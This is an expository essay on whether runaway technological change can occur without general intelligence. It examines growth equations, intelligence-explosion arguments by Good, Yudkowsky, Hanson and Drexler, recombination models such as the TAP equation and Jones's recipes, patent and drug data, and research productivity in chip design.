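# Exponential Technological Change Without General Intelligence: Recombination, Artificial Evolution and Automated Design

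## What runaway technological change means, and why it may need self-redesign

Runaway technological change is change whose results speed up further change, so that growth is exponential or faster. Better machine tools make the next machine tools cheaper to build, a richer economy pays for more research, and faster computers shorten the work of designing their successors. Writers about the future often call the outcome a "technological singularity". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings of that phrase, which make different claims. "Accelerating change" means only that change speeds up, while "self-improving technology" adds that it does so because better technology allows faster development of new technology. An "intelligence explosion" is the narrower case in which smarter systems improve themselves and so produce still smarter systems.

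Popular accounts of runaway technological change usually centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and solve problems across most fields about as well as a person. Working designs also come from processes without AGI. Natural selection produced the eye, engineers and markets produced the jet engine, and some computer programs find useful designs by trial and error. Could processes like these sustain runaway change, and if so, could they do it without changing how they search?

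A search procedure here means the whole process of making design variants, testing them, keeping some and reusing them. Self-redesign happens when a process changes its own search procedure as well as its designs. For example, an engineer who puts a new alloy into a bridge changes a design, while one who works out how to simulate bridges on a computer changes how everyone searches for bridge designs afterwards.

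"Without general intelligence" has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading excludes AGI but allows people to take part, so all industrial history up to the first computers qualifies. The strong reading excludes both human and artificial general intelligence, so it covers the evolution of bacteria but not the development of the jet engine. A program that people set up and then leave alone is an intermediate case, because human intelligence went into its goal and the test it applies to designs, but not into each design.

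### A growth rule

Let A stand for the level of technology. A simple rule for its growth is

dA/dt = cA^p

where dA/dt is the speed of progress, c sets the general pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly the existing technology helps to produce more. Start with A = 1 and c = 0.1.

With p = 1/2, existing technology speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns, so A has to quadruple before progress goes twice as fast. The solution is A = (1 + 0.05t)², which gives 2.25 at time 10. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, speed is proportional to level, A = e^(0.1t), and the doubling time stays at 6.9 units. This is exponential growth. With p = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes 5 units, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity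 at a finite date, here time 10.

| Exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | infinite |

The exponent does not have to be near 2 for this to happen. At p = 1.1 the same formula still reaches infinity, but later, at time 100. Some economists conclude that exponents above 1 must be wrong, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time. If a curve fits well for centuries and then goes to infinity, the infinity may just mark the point where something left out of the equation takes over. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has a different doubt. He sees no good theoretical reason why knowledge should grow in proportion to a power of itself greater than 1, and he leans towards growth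 that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

Exponential growth in anything physical also has to end. Even if a civilisation spread into space at the speed of light, the volume it reached would grow only as the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth. Growth with a ceiling usually follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Data that look exponential so far are therefore compatible with either long continued growth or an early levelling off.

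Even a p well above 1 is weak evidence about how the search works. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg sets out, people live at a constant subsistence income, so population L rises as far as technology A allows. Output is proportional to (AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Every person has the same chance of inventing something, and inventions build on earlier inventions, so dA/dt = BLA, with B constant. Because income per head is constant, L must be proportional to A^((1−α)/α). Substituting this into the equation for dA/dt makes the rate of technological growth proportional to A^(1/α). The exponent is greater than 1 because α is less than 1, and at α = 1/2 it is 2.

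In Kremer's model, the population grows, but people don't get better at thinking and each person keeps inventing at the same rate. Several authors found that a hyperbolic curve fitted the real human population rather well, although the fit has failed since about 1970.

If a program that improves its designs by the rule dA/dt = cA also gets better at searching, so that c = 0.1A, the rule becomes dA/dt = 0.1A², the bottom row of the table. A growing number of searchers with an unchanging method can produce the same curve, so fast growth alone does not prove self-redesign.

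Any claim about the exponent of "technology" also depends on what its author chose to measure. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so a researcher who measures progress by the logarithm will report no acceleration.

### More copies, or new kinds of thing

Growth in quantity can be mistaken for progress in design. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from local rock. If, for simplicity, every factory built one copy a year, after ten years there would be 1,024 factories with a total mass of 102,400 tons, but nothing would have been invented, because every factory would follow the blueprint that the first brought from Earth. The study's team did expect better models later, but the improvements would come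 from outside, "by remote design and control".

The theory behind the factory has the same gap. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine floating among spare parts. The machine follows instructions on a tape to pick out the parts it needs and assemble a duplicate, then copies the tape into the duplicate. He proved that a version on a grid of simple cells could compute, build anything its stock of parts allowed, and reproduce. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that he largely did not address whether a line of these machines could become better, meaning more efficient or able to do more things.

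Change is open-ended if it can keep producing new kinds of things, not only better versions of the same thing. The lunar factories are not open-ended, however fast they run. A process that produced one new kind of organ every ten million years would be open-ended, though extremely slow. A steep curve is therefore evidence only of speed, and novelty needs separate evidence.

### Where the acceleration would come from

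The classic argument for self-redesign comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

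Good calls the explosion unquestionable, which is too strong. His premises imply that each machine designs a better one, but not how much better. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the second scores 10 points more, the third adds another 5, the fourth another 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly.

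Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as the central problem and calls it the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He borrows the symbol k from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. In the first nuclear pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, which was enough to double the neutron level every two minutes.

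Yudkowsky also gives the argument that an intelligence explosion could fizzle in the same way. For many problems in computer science, a steady gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. If a program puts in work w and gets back only log(w), then reinvests it and gets log(w + log(w)), the sequence levels off almost at once. A program can therefore redesign itself without producing runaway change.

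Yudkowsky bases his case for an intelligence explosion on the fact that people have never been able to redesign their own brains. They used the gains from agriculture, science and computers to improve all three further, but they couldn't use them to build a bigger brain, faster neurons or better low-level routines for thinking. He argues that natural selection has hardly changed its methods either. Species accumulate adaptations through the same process of mutation, recombination and reproduction, and inventions that alter the process itself, such as sex, are rare. (Biologists have evidence that organisms' way of varying evolves more than this allows.) A program that could rewrite its own methods would have neither limitation, and Yudkowsky expects its growth curve to be far steeper than the human one.

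He cites human ancestry as evidence that improvements would not run out. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It is evidence against one kind of barrier, in which the effort required multiplies with every step, but only over one stretch of one lineage. It does not show whether a program could keep finding improvements to its own code with roughly the same effort each time. The closest thing to a direct test of that is the record of programs that have tried, such as Eurisko.

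A model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, also in Sandberg's survey, shows how much growth can depend on whether computers do the research that makes them faster. Suppose computer speed is e^X, where X is the stock of knowledge. If a constant number of people do the research, X rises linearly and computer speed rises exponentially, roughly as in Moore's law. If the computers do the research themselves, then dX/dt = e^X, and a stock that starts at zero reaches infinity at time 1. Moravec thought the model greatly overstated how much knowledge increases speed, but he still got infinities when he assumed a weaker link. He assumes throughout that the computers can do the researchers' job, which is close to assuming general intelligence at the outset.

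The economist Robin Hanson instead expects growth to come from many parts and inputs spread across an economy. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also thinks that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones. If so, a single improvement in method is unlikely to matter much.

Hanson argues against what he calls a "local" explosion, in which one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a world scale, find a big innovation in the system's architecture and race ahead (reprinted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He objects that this requires "quite unusual lumpiness" by the standards of past innovation (quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*). Lumpiness is the share of progress that arrives in a few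 large steps instead of many small ones. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he adds that very lumpy advances, advances that broadly improve abilities, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, and that all three together are rarer still. How much rarer depends on whether the three properties tend to occur together. A technique that improves nearly everything might well arrive in one large step, and its owners would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

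The long historical record also supports Hanson. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few exponential modes, which seem to match hunting, farming and industry and had doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The growth rate was roughly constant within each mode, and each transition took less time than output had needed to double in the previous mode. A hyperbolic curve fitted worse. Human brains stayed much the same through all three modes, so growth can speed up enormously without any redesign of the human mind. However, methods of discovery did change, and three modes give only two transitions to learn from. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions extrapolating such a trend without a causal mechanism to support it.

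Hanson does predict very fast growth, with output doubling in months in his model of an economy with machine intelligence. This is largely because machines can replace workers and factories can produce them on demand, while human workers take years to raise. Sandberg notes that technical progress in the model does not even speed up as the economy grows. Because the forecast requires machines as capable as human workers, it does not satisfy the weak reading, though the historical record does.

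The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI progress can feed on itself without any single system redesigning itself. He reasons that advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research that aren't yet automated are human tasks, so advances in AI will speed up all of AI research. Drexler calls this recursive improvement "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". One tool tunes the settings of neural networks, another searches for better network layouts, and a third looks for better training algorithms. None of them rewrites itself or needs to understand the others, and developers build their results into the next round of tools.

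This still counts as self-redesign under the definition above, because the research process as a whole changes how it searches, even though none of its parts does so alone. Drexler disagrees with Good and Yudkowsky much more about where the change happens than about whether it has to happen.

His argument depends mostly on its first step, which supposes that AI will eventually cover every human task. A collection of tools with that range is general by any ordinary standard. Drexler agrees, writing in his slides for a workshop talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), that "Automated service development is general intelligence". At full automation, then, his picture has no general agent, but it does contain an artificial general intelligence spread over many programs, so it fails the weak reading. It passes that reading only at earlier stages, where people still do part of the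 work. In 2019 he expected people to go on defining the search spaces and supplying the fundamental ideas for some time. The work left to people limits the pace. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, even instant automation of the rest makes the whole only ten times faster. Drexler answers that narrow automation can still matter a great deal, because it speeds up the building and testing of ideas that people have already had.

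### Five questions

We cannot tell from growth curves which of these positions is right, so we have to examine how particular processes work internally. We can ask the same five questions about each process, whether it is a species, an industry or a piece of software.

1. **What makes the variants?** The step that produces a new candidate from old ones is the variation operator. It may be a random mutation, an engineer's idea or a language model's edit. It may also be recombination, which joins parts of existing designs into a new one. The answer largely settles whether general intelligence takes part, and of which kind.

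2. **What selects them?** The evaluator is whatever decides which candidates survive, such as a test score, a market or survival itself. If people wrote the test, they put some of their own understanding into the process, even where every variant was random.

3. **What does the process store for reuse?** Some processes keep only the current best design. Others keep an archive, a store of past designs from which later ones can start, so that a part which is useless today can turn out to be useful later.

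4. **Which parts of its search procedure can the process change?** The lunar factory could change none. Other processes may be able to alter the variation operator and leave the evaluator alone, or alter the archive and nothing else. Yudkowsky's argument predicts a sharp difference between processes that can rework nearly everything and those that cannot. Hanson's predicts that any one such change will matter little beside the sum of the others.

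5. **How did the rate of progress behave?** It may have slowed, held steady, grown exponentially or done better than that, and the answer needs a stated yardstick and a record long enough to show more than the first bend of a logistic curve. It also needs a count of the inputs, since a process that finds twice as much with twice the computers has not become any better at searching.

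## Human technology as recombination of existing parts

The economist W. Brian Arthur holds that people make new technologies by combining parts of older ones, and that each new technology can then serve as a part in later ones. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak, who simulated this process with logic circuits, write that new technologies are "never created from nothing" (quoted in Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, *Invention as a combinatorial process*, 2015). An incandescent light bulb, for instance, combines electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb.

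If Arthur is right, technological change could speed up without anyone becoming better at inventing. Each invention adds a part that later inventions can use, and more parts allow more combinations.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the set of things one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Gutenberg's printing press was in the adjacent possible of fifteenth-century Europe, which already had paper, ink, wine presses and skilled metalworkers. The smartphone, an example from *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), was still out of reach because nobody had yet made a telephone, a radio or a semiconductor. Each invention usually brings new things into the adjacent possible.

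### The TAP equation

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula that turns the theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) into a rule for counting things. Let M(t) be the number of kinds of thing that exist at step t. Then

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i), where i runs from 2 to M(t)

The term (1 − μ)M(t) is the number of things that survive from the previous step after a fraction μ becomes obsolete or extinct. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M. For example, C(3, 2) = 3 because three things form three pairs. The success rate αᵢ is the share of those combinations that turn into something new during the step. The sum adds the successes among pairs, triples and so on, up to the single combination that uses everything.

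Suppose every combination succeeds and nothing goes out of use. Two things form one pair, making 3 things in total. Those three form three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to 7. In general, M things form 2^M − M − 1 combinations of two or more, so adding the original M gives a new total of 2^M − 1. The total after 7 is therefore 2^7 − 1 = 127, and the next is 2^127 − 1, or about 10^38. The one after that is roughly 2 raised to the power 10^38.

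Some of this is double counting, because the equation pairs the same two things again at every step. When Cortês and colleagues removed the repeats, the sequence still grew extremely fast, going 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17.

The growth is this fast because each new thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations. Every old combination remains available, and adding the new thing to any of them makes another. The doubling time therefore at least halves with each new thing.

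Real inventors succeed with very few of the combinations open to them. Lower success rates produce a long plateau before the explosion. Cortês and colleagues ran the equation with the same success rate for combinations of every size and recorded when the count passed 10 billion:

| Things at the start | Success rate | Share lost per step | Steps to 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | every combination | none | 5 |
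| 2 | 1 in 100 | none | 85 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | none | 7,800 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | none | 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 94 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 167 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1% | never |

With two things and a success rate of 1 in 100, the count at first rises by an average of 0.01 things per step. The length of the plateau depends heavily on how many things there are at the start. Ten things form 1,013 combinations, so even at a success rate of 1 in 10,000 the explosion comes after 20 steps, compared with 7,800 when starting from two things.

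Everything eventually disappears if losses exceed gains at the start. Two things with a success rate of 1 in 100 gain 0.01 per step and lose 2μ, where μ is the loss rate, so gains and losses balance at μ = 0.5%. Below that rate, growth always becomes explosive, though at 0.499% this takes 504 steps. Once the count has risen a little, gains grow so much faster than losses that the losses no longer matter.

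Cortês and colleagues also tested the idea that large combinations may be harder to make work than small ones, by dividing the success rate by a fixed number for every part after the first. Starting from two things, the explosion comes after 18 steps with a divisor of 10, after 144 with 100, and after 1,392 with 1,000. A larger divisor delays the explosion roughly in proportion but does not prevent it.

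People also improve things one at a time, as when a manufacturer releases a new model to fix a fault in the last one. In another variant of the equation, each existing thing gives rise to a modified version at a rate of 1% per step, while combinations succeed only once in a million. The count then grows exponentially for about 200 steps. At around step 210, when there are about 17 things, combinations overtake single improvements and the count explodes. Cortês and colleagues point out that the curve is so close to exponential until then that it gives essentially no warning. Exponential data can therefore precede either an explosion or a levelling off.

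Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, objects that the equation assumes unlimited resources, and proposes a version in which making new things uses up a resource that regrows. In his simulations, when the resource's growth rate is 0.2, production plateaus, then rises steeply to a sustained high level. At 0.1, it goes through repeated booms and busts because each burst of production exhausts the resource. At 0.075, it collapses after a brief start. The simulations show that a growing supply of possible combinations does not guarantee explosive growth. They don't indicate which outcome to expect, because Andrecut chose the growth rates to illustrate the three outcomes and did not estimate them from any economy.

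### Most combinations are useless

A more basic objection is that the equation counts combinations, while economic growth depends on useful ones. Jones repeats a story in which the economist Paul Romer told a seminar how enormous the number of possible combinations is. George Akerlof, another economist, reportedly agreed, then asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!"

The equation's success rates arguably allow for this already, but the runs above hold those rates fixed as the stock grows, and the theory gives no reason why they should stay fixed. If the share of combinations worth making falls as fast as the number of combinations rises, there is no explosion.

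An earlier model, in Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner's *Towards a physics of evolution*, explicitly allows for useless combinations. It starts with a fixed list of everything that could ever exist and a random table of which pairs can produce which new things. Most pairs produce nothing. With an average of five productive pairs for each item on the list, their growth equation levels off at about 2.2% of the list if 2% of the items exist at the start. If 10% exist at the start, the new items make so many further pairs possible that the process goes on to produce nearly everything on the list. Growth can be explosive for a while, but it is never open-ended, because the list is finite. They also found that removing enough items from a full system sets off a cascade in which other items disappear because their parts can no longer be made.

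The economist Martin Weitzman published a growth model in 1998 in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. As Jones summarises it, the number of possible ideas grows so fast that it soon stops being a constraint, and growth depends instead on people's limited capacity to process ideas. For example, 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs and 200 ideas form 19,900. If the world's laboratories can test 50 pairs a year and one in ten works, they get five new ideas a year in either case. Getting more would require more laboratories or faster tests.

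In his own model, Jones keeps the combinatorial explosion and explains why its effect on productivity may be mild. He compares ideas to recipes. Each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or not, so there are 2^N possible recipes. The quality of each recipe is a random draw, and the economy uses only the best one found so far.

How good will the best of K recipes be? The chance that the next recipe beats it is about 1/K. Weather records work the same way: if the climate is steady, the chance that the latest of K days is the hottest of them all is 1 in K. Now suppose that the chance of a recipe being better than some level z is e^(−z), so that excellent recipes quickly become rare as the standard rises. Statisticians call this a thin-tailed distribution. Setting e^(−z) equal to 1/K gives z = ln K as the approximate quality of the best recipe. With K = 2^N, this becomes

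z = ln 2^N = N ln 2

The logarithm cancels the combinatorial explosion, and the quality of the best recipe rises only in proportion to the number of ingredients.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Best quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10^24 | 55.5 |

If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity grows at the same rate. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows this way because the number of researchers does. If a constant number of researchers instead added the same number of ingredients every year, the quality of the best recipe would rise by a constant amount each year. A growth rate of 2% would fall to 1% by the time quality had doubled. Sustaining exponential growth in the model therefore requires more and more researchers, even though the supply of recipes is practically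 endless.

The result depends on how rare excellent recipes are. If quality follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, productivity still grows exponentially but at half the rate. If the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, very good recipes are common enough for growth to be faster than exponential. If quality follows the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, excellent recipes are so rare that an exponentially growing number of ingredients gives only linear progress. If quality has a hard ceiling, more recipes only bring the best one closer to it. Jones also assumes that the quality of one recipe gives no information about the quality of another. This is doubtful for recipes that share most of their ingredients, and he leaves the correlated case to later work.

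Nobody can observe the distribution directly, but Jones tests one of its consequences. With thin tails, each improvement on the best existing idea tends to be small, so steady growth requires an exponentially rising number of improvements per year. In an older model by the economist Samuel Kortum, excellent ideas are more common and each improvement tends to be large, so a constant number per year is enough. Kortum had noted that American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000.

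The law on patents changed in between, so Jones also looks at a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified by comparing the text of each patent with earlier and later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, which favours Jones, although it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. Even without computers and electronics, the count still grew by an average of 2% a year from 1950. This is evidence against a constant flow of new ideas, but much weaker support for the particular distributions that give exponential growth.

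Jones himself raises another difficulty. Adding one ingredient to a stock of 40 creates more than a trillion new recipes, and researchers don't try them all. He answers that people can dismiss chicken ice cream at a glance, much as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. This is plausible, but it means that the search relies mostly on human judgement. A process without people would need another way to avoid testing a trillion bad recipes.

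### Evidence from patents and medicines

To measure how much invention is recombination, Youn and colleagues used as their list of parts the roughly 161,000 technology codes with which the United States Patent and Trademark Office classifies inventions. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring and testing. Examiners give each patent the codes that describe what is new about it. When they introduce a new code, the office reclassifies older patents that used the same technology.

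The team analysed patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% carried at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12% of recent ones. About 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an existing one. That share stayed roughly constant for almost two centuries, although new codes became much rarer after about 1870.

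This supports Arthur's account of where inventions come from, but not a TAP-like explosion. Youn and colleagues calculated that possible combinations vastly outnumbered those in use, and that the gap kept widening. Yet the number in use only grew in step with the number of patents, as one would expect if Weitzman is right that the scarce resource is people's capacity to work on combinations.

The figures depend on how finely the patent office divides up technology. A modest variation on an old invention may get a new combination of codes if the codes are narrow, and a radical invention might get an old combination if they are broad. Jones cites a different count of American patents, in which the share based on a new combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades, rather than staying constant. A new combination can also consist mostly of closely related technologies.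 The patent for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class of technology. Youn and colleagues say that their study doesn't address the quality of inventions, so it can't settle Akerlof's objection.

More recently, Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, studied patented small-molecule anti-allergic drugs, using functional groups as the parts rather than parts defined by the patent office. Functional groups are small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties, and software can identify them in any molecule. Teng counted a drug as novel if it contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used, and as a recombination if it combined known groups for the first time. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of the new drugs were recombinations and 13% were novel. The novel share fell over time.

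New functional groups were rare in Teng's data, but they seem to have been worth more. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups produced a larger stock market response to their patents and received more citations from later patents. In a model that Teng fitted to these data, removing all recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run, because new groups become ever harder to find. The long-run result comes from the model's assumptions, not observation, and the data cover one small branch of medicine. Still, the data suggest that an industry can keep producing new designs for decades from a slowly growing stock of parts.

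In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) explain why such an industry need not grow to infinity in a finite time. They treat technology codes as the parts and patents as the combinations. The number of codes grew roughly linearly until about 1980, while the number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes, and so exponentially over time. In the TAP equation, every successful combination immediately becomes a part for further combinations. Most patents do not add a new code, so this feedback is largely missing from their patent model, and the modelled number of patents stays finite.

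Bellina and colleagues fit the TAP equation to several historical records, but they choose a different form of it for each. They include combinations of every size for major events in the history of life, but only pairs for world population. An equation that can take a new form for each set of data will usually fit, so a good fit is weak evidence that combination caused the growth.

### More people, more inventions

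Bellina and colleagues justify using pairs to model population by pointing out that reproduction takes two people. The number of possible pairs grows as the square of the population, and growth proportional to that square is hyperbolic. But doubling the number of people does not by itself quadruple the number of children they have. Kremer's 1993 model gives a better reason for the same curve.

In that model, more people make more inventions and better technology feeds more people. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size. If 100 million people take 1,000 years to double, 200 million will take 500 years and 400 million will take 250. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the population would become infinite after 2,000 years.

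Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years and found that, over most of history, population grew faster when it was larger. He also found that, among societies with no technological contact with one another, those that began with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. The comparison is suggestive, but only a few such societies exist, and they also differ in climate and land.

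In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population figures from the year 1 to 1958. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Bellina and colleagues use this example to warn against taking such dates seriously. The date depends greatly on where the data stop. A fit to the data of Charlemagne's time would have put infinity about 300 years ahead, and a fit to the data of Napoleon's time about 30 years ahead. Infinity also appears only when the formula treats time as continuous. If the same process advances in separate steps, as in the TAP equation, the count can become absurdly large but is finite at every date.

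World population stopped following the curve in about 1970. The feedback in Kremer's model depends on people having more children as output rises, but in country after country they began to have fewer as they became richer. Technology kept improving, but this no longer brought a matching increase in the number of potential inventors. In high-income countries, women now have fewer than two children on average. Jones examines what would happen if the world's population shrank, in a paper whose abstract appears in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. In standard growth models, living standards then stagnate instead of growing exponentially, while the population gradually vanishes.

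Recombination can supply more possible inventions than anyone could use, but in both Kremer's and Jones's models the pace of invention depends on how many people look for them, so it accelerated while that number grew. Countries can offset a falling population for a while by training a larger share of people as researchers, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Once it reaches that limit, they would need each researcher to find more, or something other than people to do the searching.

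### Inventors whose brains stayed the same

Human technology meets only the weak reading of "without general intelligence", because inventors can learn and solve problems across most fields. People use general intelligence at nearly every step. They think of the combinations, discard most of them before building anything, and decide as engineers and buyers which of the rest to keep. Patent examiners also select combinations, but mainly for novelty.

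People preserve past designs unusually well. The design of an abandoned machine can survive in a drawing, a book or a patent, whereas a species' genes are lost when it dies out. Youn and colleagues found that 89% of all technology codes had appeared on patents applied for since 2000, including codes for seemingly obsolete technologies. Inventors can therefore use an old part long after it was first designed, when a new combination makes it useful.

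People have changed how they search for inventions, through the scientific method, research laboratories and computers, without redesigning their own brains. Teng describes how drug companies now use automated equipment to screen up to millions of molecules for a desired effect, where a chemist once had to make and test them one by one. Research teams have also grown larger, which Jones suggests may be necessary for judging more complicated combinations. These changes are self-redesign in the sense defined earlier, since the process of invention changed its own search procedure.

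Exponential growth does not require better research methods in Kremer's model, where population growth alone drives the acceleration, or in Jones's, provided that the number of researchers keeps rising. The historical record can't show whether better methods were necessary, because population grew and research methods improved together for most of the period. Separating the two effects requires an industry with a precise measure of progress and a good count of its researchers. Computer chips come closest, and the research effort needed for each improvement in them has risen steeply.

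## Chip design software and Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in 1965. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain earlier ones, and Moore's law is probably the longest-running exponential trend in which a technology's products help to design their successors.

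### From code to a finished chip

A chip starts as a specification of what it should do and how fast. Engineers choose an architecture, meaning the main parts and how data move between them, and then describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog, which looks much like computer code. One line might tell the chip to add two numbers and store the result at the next tick of its clock. Engineers check this code by simulating it, and then run a series of programs that turn it into a pattern a factory can make:

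1. **Logic synthesis** translates the code into simple logic gates and produces a netlist, which lists the components and the connections between them.
2. **Placement** gives every component a position on the chip.
3. **Routing** draws the wires through several layers of metal.
4. **Timing and power analysis** calculates whether signals arrive before the next clock tick and how much electricity the circuit uses.
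5. **Final verification** checks the layout against the original description and the factory's rules.

All of these programs are narrow. A placement program can't write Verilog, and a router can't decide what the chip is for.

Placement shows how such a program searches. To estimate wire length quickly before the wires exist, the program draws the smallest box around the points that a wire must join and adds the box's width to its height. Points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6) need a box 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, moves or swaps components at random and scores each result with this formula, which people wrote. It keeps every change that lowers the total estimated length. It also accepts some that raise it, less and less often as the run goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck in the first decent layout.

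The formula is only a proxy for what engineers want. Routing determines which wires take detours and which signals arrive late, so nobody can predict timing accurately from placement alone, as the chip design researcher Igor Markov explains in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). When the wires don't fit or a signal is late, engineers have to change the design. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) reports that experts spent several weeks working with placement tools on each of the dozens of blocks in a modern chip. The industry therefore fits only the weak reading of "without general intelligence".

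Faster chips let these programs try more layouts per hour, but researchers had to change how the programs search. They divided circuits into ever smaller pieces in the 1960s, turned to simulated annealing in the 1980s, and later wrote programs that treat components as electric charges that repel one another. Companies also keep libraries of gates and larger blocks that engineers reuse in later designs.

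### How much research each doubling took

The feedback from chips to chip design could in principle have made progress speed up. It could also have been too weak to matter, with the doubling sustained by ever more engineers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the two sides using a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

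They took the growth rate from Moore's law, since doubling every two years amounts to about 35% a year. To count researchers, they added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers. A budget of $10 million at a wage of $100,000 would count as 100 researchers. They used patents to estimate how much of the research at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung concerned semiconductors.

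By this measure, the industry had 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, while the growth rate stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If the number of researchers had risen smoothly, the figures would look like this:

| Year | Researchers (1971 = 1) | Growth per unit of research | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 35% | 35% |
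| 1981 | 2 | 17.5% | 35% |
| 1992 | 4 | 8.8% | 35% |
| 2002 | 8 | 4.4% | 35% |
| 2014 | 18 | 1.9% | 35% |

Someone who looked only at the last column would see a steady exponential and might conclude that inventing was as easy as ever.

The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted, and narrower or broader definitions give factors from 8 to 26. Counting only Intel's research budget gives a factor of 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they would exaggerate the decline if they had missed much early research. Part of the decline may also come from researchers duplicating one another's work as their numbers grow. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole decline.

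Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would instead have taken 14% longer than the one before. The first would have needed two years and the eleventh nearly eight. By 2014 chips would have been about 1,000 times as dense as in 1971, rather than about 3 million times. This assumes that the difficulty depends on how far the technology has advanced and not on the date, but it gives an idea of how much of the exponential growth came from hiring. In the growth rule from the first section, a 14% increase per doubling corresponds to an exponent p of about 0.8, which is too low for exponential growth.

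The researchers of 2014 also had far better tools than those of 1971. Their computers were thousands of times faster, and software did work that engineers had once done by hand. Measured productivity already includes any help from these tools, and it fell anyway. Without them it would presumably have fallen further, though the data can't show by how much. Design software also explains only part of Moore's law. New manufacturing processes make transistors smaller, and the software helps engineers use the additional transistors.

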